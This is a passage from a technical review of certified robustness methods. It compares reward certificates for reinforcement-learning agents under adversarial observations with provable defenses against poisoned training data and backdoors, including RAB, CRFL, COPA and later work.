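Kumar and colleagues, who worked on reward certificates at the same time as the CROP team, show that the usual smoothing proof fails when an attacker can watch the agent's actions. The agent's first action may reveal something about the noise it has just drawn, and the attacker can then choose the second change to the observations to suit that noise. The usual proof compares two Gaussian distributions that differ only in their centres, but the attacked observations no longer follow such a distribution.

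Their solution is an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. They first show that for any attacker who acts at random, some deterministic attacker does at least as much damage. They then simplify the deterministic attacker one step at a time. In the worst case, the damage depends only on the size of the remaining changes and not on their direction, so the attacker loses nothing by moving the budget for a later step to the step before it. Repeating this leaves an attacker who spends the whole budget on the first number of the first observation and so has nothing to adapt to. The usual proof then applies. If an outcome has probability p without an attack, it keeps a probability of at least

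Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B is the l2 norm of all the changes in the episode together. The attacker can spread B evenly or save it for a few crucial frames.

Wu and colleagues concede that GRE can't be applied against an adaptive attacker, because its proof requires the noise for every step in advance. They correctly say that LoAct and LoRE don't have this limitation. LoAct's radius covers every change up to that size, however the attacker chose it, and LoRE's tree includes every action that such changes could cause. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) is therefore too sweeping when it describes CROP as handling only non-adaptive attackers.

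The concession is broader than necessary even for GRE. Setting B to ε√H in the theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives exactly GRE's percentile formula for the same kind of noisy agent, so the percentile bound also holds against adaptive attackers, though with a different proof. The mean bound holds against them too, because it is looser than the theorem requires. In the example above, the theorem limits the loss to about 42% of the range of returns, while GRE's mean bound subtracts 89%.

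Kumar and colleagues don't discuss CROP. Their method certifies whether the return exceeds a threshold and also combines many thresholds into a bound on the mean return, though Wu and colleagues describe it as doing only the first. The method needs only the returns, so it also works for continuous actions. Kumar and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, where the action is an acceleration. LoAct and LoRE compare a finite list of actions, so they can't be used on Mountain Car without modification.

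On CartPole and on a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed agents' guaranteed mean return was higher than what undefended agents achieved under attack. The method failed on a full game of Pong, which runs until one side has 21 goals. The proof allows for games in which one early change ruins all later rewards, but each round of Pong depends only loosely on the one before. An attacker needs a larger total budget to spoil more rounds, and a guarantee against that budget would require stronger noise than the agent can tolerate.

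### Later reward certificates

ReCePS replaces the thresholds with a convex optimization problem that minimizes the mean return over all distributions close enough to the unattacked one. Mu and colleagues report higher floors than Kumar and colleagues under larger attacks, especially on Freeway. The improvement probably comes from the handling of samples and thresholds. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that reaches their bound exactly, and the same construction extends to all thresholds at once, so with unlimited samples no valid method that uses only the distribution of unattacked returns can do better.

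ReCePS also covers attackers limited by the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. An l2 certificate with the same budget already covers these attackers, because the l2 norm of a change is never larger than its l1 norm. A more substantial addition is a certificate against an attacker who replaces a limited number of the agent's actions. For this certificate, the smoothing sometimes makes the agent choose a different action at random.

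More recently, researchers have tried to train agents that are easier to certify. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which Bo Li co-authored, rewards a network during training for widening the gap between its two highest Q-values, which also determines LoAct's radius. Doing this directly made the network overestimate its Q-values, so the method also trains a second network in the ordinary way and has the first imitate its choices. When certified with the bound from Kumar and colleagues, the resulting agents had up to twice the guaranteed mean return of agents trained with noise alone or with other baseline methods. The method works only for Q-learning with discrete actions.

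*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends ReCePS to users who care more about bad outcomes than about the average outcome. It certifies a lower bound on a score that is roughly the mean return minus a penalty for the return's variance. In tests on CartPole, a moon-landing game and a machine replacement problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified lower bounds than agents trained only for the mean, particularly against larger attacks. This was often true even when the bound was on the mean return alone. Too much caution in training eventually lowered the bounds.

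## Guarantees against poisoned training data

The certificates described so far protect a finished model from altered inputs. In a poisoning attack, someone alters the data a model learns from. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains it. A backdoored model is usually about as accurate on clean inputs as any other model, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

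The lab's two main certificates against poisoning assume different attackers, and neither is much use against the attacker the other assumes. RAB adds noise to the training data to guard against an attacker who can change many examples, but only slightly, for instance by adding a faint pattern to photographs. COPA splits the data among many models to guard against an attacker who can change only a few records but can replace them with anything.

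### Adding noise to the training set

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, treat the training set as one more input to the classifier. They can then apply randomized smoothing to it:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the features of every training example, and leave the labels alone.
2. Train a model on the noisy data.
3. Compute a hash of the trained model's file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. Use the hash as the random seed for one more noise vector, and store this vector with the model.
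4. Repeat the first three steps with fresh noise, up to 1,000 times.
5. To classify an input, add each model's stored vector to it, let the models vote, and compute pA and pB from the counts.

Models trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so they need the stored noise at test time. Since the hash fixes the noise for each model, the proof can treat the noise as part of the model. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this step raised certified accuracy from about 20% to about 80% at small radii.

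If r poisoned examples all carry the same pattern δ, the result of the vote can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r)) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm of the pattern. This is the usual smoothing radius divided by √r, because r copies of the pattern move the training set as a whole by a distance of √r · ‖δ‖. If the patterns differ, the square root of the sum of their squared norms must stay below the usual radius. Weber and colleagues also prove that pA and pB alone can't support a larger bound.

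The guarantee compares two smoothed models on the same test input. One was trained on the poisoned data, and the other on the same data with the patterns removed but the attacker's labels kept. If the patterns are within the bound, both models give the same prediction. Mislabeling ten images without adding a pattern therefore counts as a change of size zero, so RAB would still certify every prediction with a clear majority, even though both models were trained on the wrong labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that such label flipping can still succeed. The test input also carries the pattern in both cases, so the pattern alone might fool the model trained without it, as an evasion attack would.

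*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), written at about the same time, covers changes to labels as well as features. It reports certified accuracy for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, although Weber and colleagues dismiss it as having no evaluation.

### How RAB compared with tested defenses

Weber and colleagues started from pretrained networks, as is common in poisoning research. They fine-tuned these networks on 0.1% of the training images, about 50 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their three backdoor patterns changed one pixel, four pixels or the whole image, each with an l2 norm of 0.1. On a greyscale digit, the one-pixel pattern changes that pixel by about 25 brightness steps out of 255, while the whole-image pattern changes a typical pixel by less than one step.

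They compared RAB with empirical defenses that try to find and remove poisoned examples before training. Activation clustering looks for unusual groups in the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and spectral signatures uses a matrix decomposition to look for outliers. The table gives the results for the one-pixel pattern. The first four columns of scores cover only test images on which the attack fooled an undefended model, so an undefended model would score 0% in those columns.

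| Dataset | RAB certified | RAB under attack | Activation clustering under attack | Spectral signatures under attack | RAB on clean images | Undefended model on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.5% | 41.2% | 64.3% | 3.4% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.5% | 42.9% | 31.4% | 31.2% | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.9% | 38.6% | 44.7% | 47.8% | 91.6% | 93.0% |

Activation clustering was more accurate than RAB under attack in six of the nine combinations of dataset and pattern, so Weber and colleagues are generous to RAB when they call its accuracy comparable to that of the other defenses. Activation clustering might have done even better with larger training sets, because outliers are hard to recognize among 50 images. RAB's advantage is its proof that, for the images it certified, no other set of training patterns within the bound could have changed the answer, whereas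 an attacker who knows about activation clustering may find a way around it.

RAB takes less computation for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. Weber and colleagues can calculate the smoothed vote exactly for these classifiers, without sampling noise or training many models. On a spam dataset, they certified 36.4% of the attacked emails when the pattern changed a single feature, while the detection methods got less than 10% right. The detection methods were at a disadvantage, though, because they normally use a neural network's internal features, which a nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't have. On images, the exact method certified less than 2%.

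### The limit set by the number of models

RAB must train a model for each vote, so it has far fewer votes than ordinary smoothing, which limits how much poisoning it can certify. On ImageNette, Weber and colleagues trained 200 models with σ = 0.2. Even if all 200 agree, the 99.9% lower bound on pA is only 0.966, which gives a total budget of about 0.365 for all the patterns. This budget allows a pattern of size 0.1 in at most 13 training examples. Certifying 100 such examples with the same noise would require a unanimous vote from about 24 million models.

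The MNIST budget is larger, at about 1.23, because σ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 models. It covers a pattern of size 0.1 in all 60 training images. But turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, so the budget covers that change in one image but not in two. A real attacker who wants a reliable backdoor would probably use a pattern at least that visible.

Weber and colleagues say RAB's limitations include the amount of computation training takes and its restriction to small patterns. They also tried differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example, but it didn't noticeably improve certified accuracy. They suggest combining RAB with methods that detect backdoors, which makes sense if the detectors catch the large patterns and the certificate covers the small ones. For the proof to hold, though, the detector would have to run separately on each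 noisy copy of the data, as part of training. If it ran before the noise was added, the attacker's patterns could influence which examples it removed, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

The lab's certificate for federated learning needs only one trained model. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) have the server limit the norm of the model's weights and add noise to them in every round. After training, 1,000 noisy copies of the final model vote on each prediction. The proof bounds how far a backdoor can move the model from the one that clean data would have produced. It assumes that all the attackers act in a single round. It also assumes that the training loss is convex, which rules out ordinary deep networks, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression. *On the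 Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that CRFL could stop a newer attack only with so much noise that accuracy collapsed. In one comparison, the later method in *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reached a certified accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 67.5% for CRFL.

### Splitting the data among many voters

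Noise is little help if the attacker can replace a whole record, since the replacement can be arbitrarily far from the original. Levine and Feizi addressed this attack in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) by training many classifiers, each on a separate part of the data, and having them vote. One poisoned record can then corrupt only one vote.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, adapt the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment itself. Such recordings, called trajectories, often come from outside sources, so an attacker may be able to slip in false ones. COPA works as follows:

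1. Compute a hash of each trajectory and use it to assign the trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups. For Atari games, the hash is the sum of all the pixel values in all the frames.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. At each state, let the policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

COPA assigns each trajectory to a group based only on that trajectory's contents. If it instead assigned trajectories in order, one inserted trajectory could move all the later ones to different groups and affect every policy.

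Wu and colleagues count an added or removed trajectory as one change. A replacement counts as two, because the original leaves its group and the new trajectory may land in another. K changes can affect at most K policies. At worst, each affected policy switches its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. The leading action is therefore safe if its margin is greater than 2K. With 36 votes against 14, the margin is 22, so the leading action is safe for K up to 10, which covers ten inserted trajectories or five replaced ones. With 11 changes, the vote could be tied at 25 each.

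This certificate has no sampling error if training on the same group always produces the same policy. A user can also compute it from data that an attacker has already altered. If the attacker made at most K changes, the clean data would have led to the same action.

### Voting over several steps

The policies disagree more in some states than in others. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the risky states are those in which the ball is approaching the paddle. Wu and colleagues try to protect such states by also counting votes from the steps just before them.

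In one example, six policies choose between two actions and are split three to three at the current step. A tie-break decides the action, so poisoning one policy can reverse the decision. Counting votes over the last seven steps instead gives 36 to 6. Each poisoned policy can switch at most seven votes, which reduces the margin of 30 by at most 14, so the leading action still wins if two policies are poisoned.

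A third voting rule picks the number of steps that gives the largest average margin, which lets the attacker manipulate that number too. In the same example, the rule uses eight steps but withstands only one poisoned policy. With two, the attacker can make it use only the current step, where the other action now wins.

The table gives results for DQN, a standard training algorithm, with 50 groups. The rewards come from agents trained on clean data, and the changes tolerated are averages over all steps.

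| Environment | Reward of one ordinary policy | Reward with single-step vote | Reward with four-step vote | Changes tolerated with single-step vote | Changes tolerated with four-step vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Counting earlier votes helps slightly in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep walking. In Breakout and Highway, it makes the agent much worse and doesn't improve the average certificate. Wu and colleagues explain that agents in these environments must change direction often, so earlier votes are a poor guide. The single-step vote lowers scores only slightly in Freeway and Highway. Its effect in Breakout is uncertain because the ordinary policy's scores varied widely between runs.

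At best, COPA can tolerate only about half as many changes as there are groups, however large the dataset is. The Freeway dataset has 121,892 trajectories, and the highest threshold at any step was about 0.02% of them. Tolerating changes equal to 1% of the data would take more than 2,400 groups with about 50 trajectories each, and policies trained on so little data might perform poorly. Wu and colleagues reply that certificates for classifiers cover similarly small shares, citing 20 examples, or 0.05%, on a traffic sign dataset. They also warn users not to rely on the guarantee if an attacker could change many trajectories or tamper with the training program.

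### A floor under the reward

COPA also certifies a minimum total reward. It adapts CROP's tree search, increasing the number of changes K instead of ε, and it also requires a deterministic environment. Wu and colleagues limited the search to 400 steps in Freeway, 75 in Breakout and 30 in Highway. Without any poisoning, the single-step DQN agent earned only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout in that time, so the certified minimums for those games could not drop by much.

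The search requires the exact set of actions that K changes could cause. A simple formula gives this set for the single-step vote, but Wu and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-complete for votes over several steps. The attacker must choose K policies whose altered votes make every rival action lose at once, which is as hard as covering a set with a limited number of its subsets. COPA therefore uses a larger set guaranteed to include every possible action. The resulting floor is still valid but may be lower than necessary.

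Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign of robustness, because an attacker who wants to cause one particular action faces the same hard problem. This protection is weak because NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. An attacker may find a good enough choice among 50 policies without solving the problem in general.

Unlike the certificate for single actions, the lower bound on reward is useful mainly to someone who has clean data and worries about later tampering. If the data are already poisoned, the bound applies to policies trained on other versions of the data, and the user can measure the actual policy's reward by running it.

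### Later certificates

For classifiers, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) later combined the two approaches in *BagFlip*. They argue that earlier general-purpose defenses either cannot handle backdoors or give ineffective certificates, a criticism that presumably includes RAB. Their method trains each voter on a random sample of the data and randomly changes features. It treats the label as one more feature, so it covers the label flipping that RAB leaves out. In tests on images and malware, they report better certificates than earlier methods against backdoors, and certificates at least as good against poisoning without a trigger in the test input.

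*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes many of these threat models in one notation. It sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the changes to their features and labels, and the change to the test input, whereas RAB has a single l2 budget for the entire training set. Separate limits make it easier to describe a particular attacker, such as one who can submit 20 photographs but must keep each one looking normal.

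For offline reinforcement learning, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticize COPA for requiring a finite list of actions and, for its reward floor, short episodes in a deterministic environment. Their method uses differentially private training, which adds noise to each update so that a few altered records can barely change the distribution of trained policies. If J is the mean reward without poisoning and b is the highest possible reward, the mean reward after poisoning is at least

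e^(−ε) · (J − bδ)

Here ε and δ measure how far the altered records can shift that distribution. If ε is 0.5 and bδ is negligible, the agent keeps at least 61% of its mean reward. The bound covers random environments and continuous actions. Liu and colleagues also tested it on a simulated running robot.

Liu and colleagues report that on Freeway the guaranteed loss stays below 50% with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages exaggerate a real improvement, because they used 976 Freeway trajectories, while the figure for COPA appears to refer to its original dataset of 121,892. In absolute numbers, their guarantee covers about 70 trajectories and COPA's covers 10 changes. COPA counts a replaced trajectory as two changes, so the comparison for replacements is roughly 70 against 5.

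The certificates for single actions also improved much more on Freeway than on Breakout. With noise chosen to give about the same reward as COPA, the new method tolerated an average of 58.7 poisoned trajectories on Freeway, compared with 10.1 for COPA. On Breakout, the averages were 7.6 for the new method and 6.6 for COPA.
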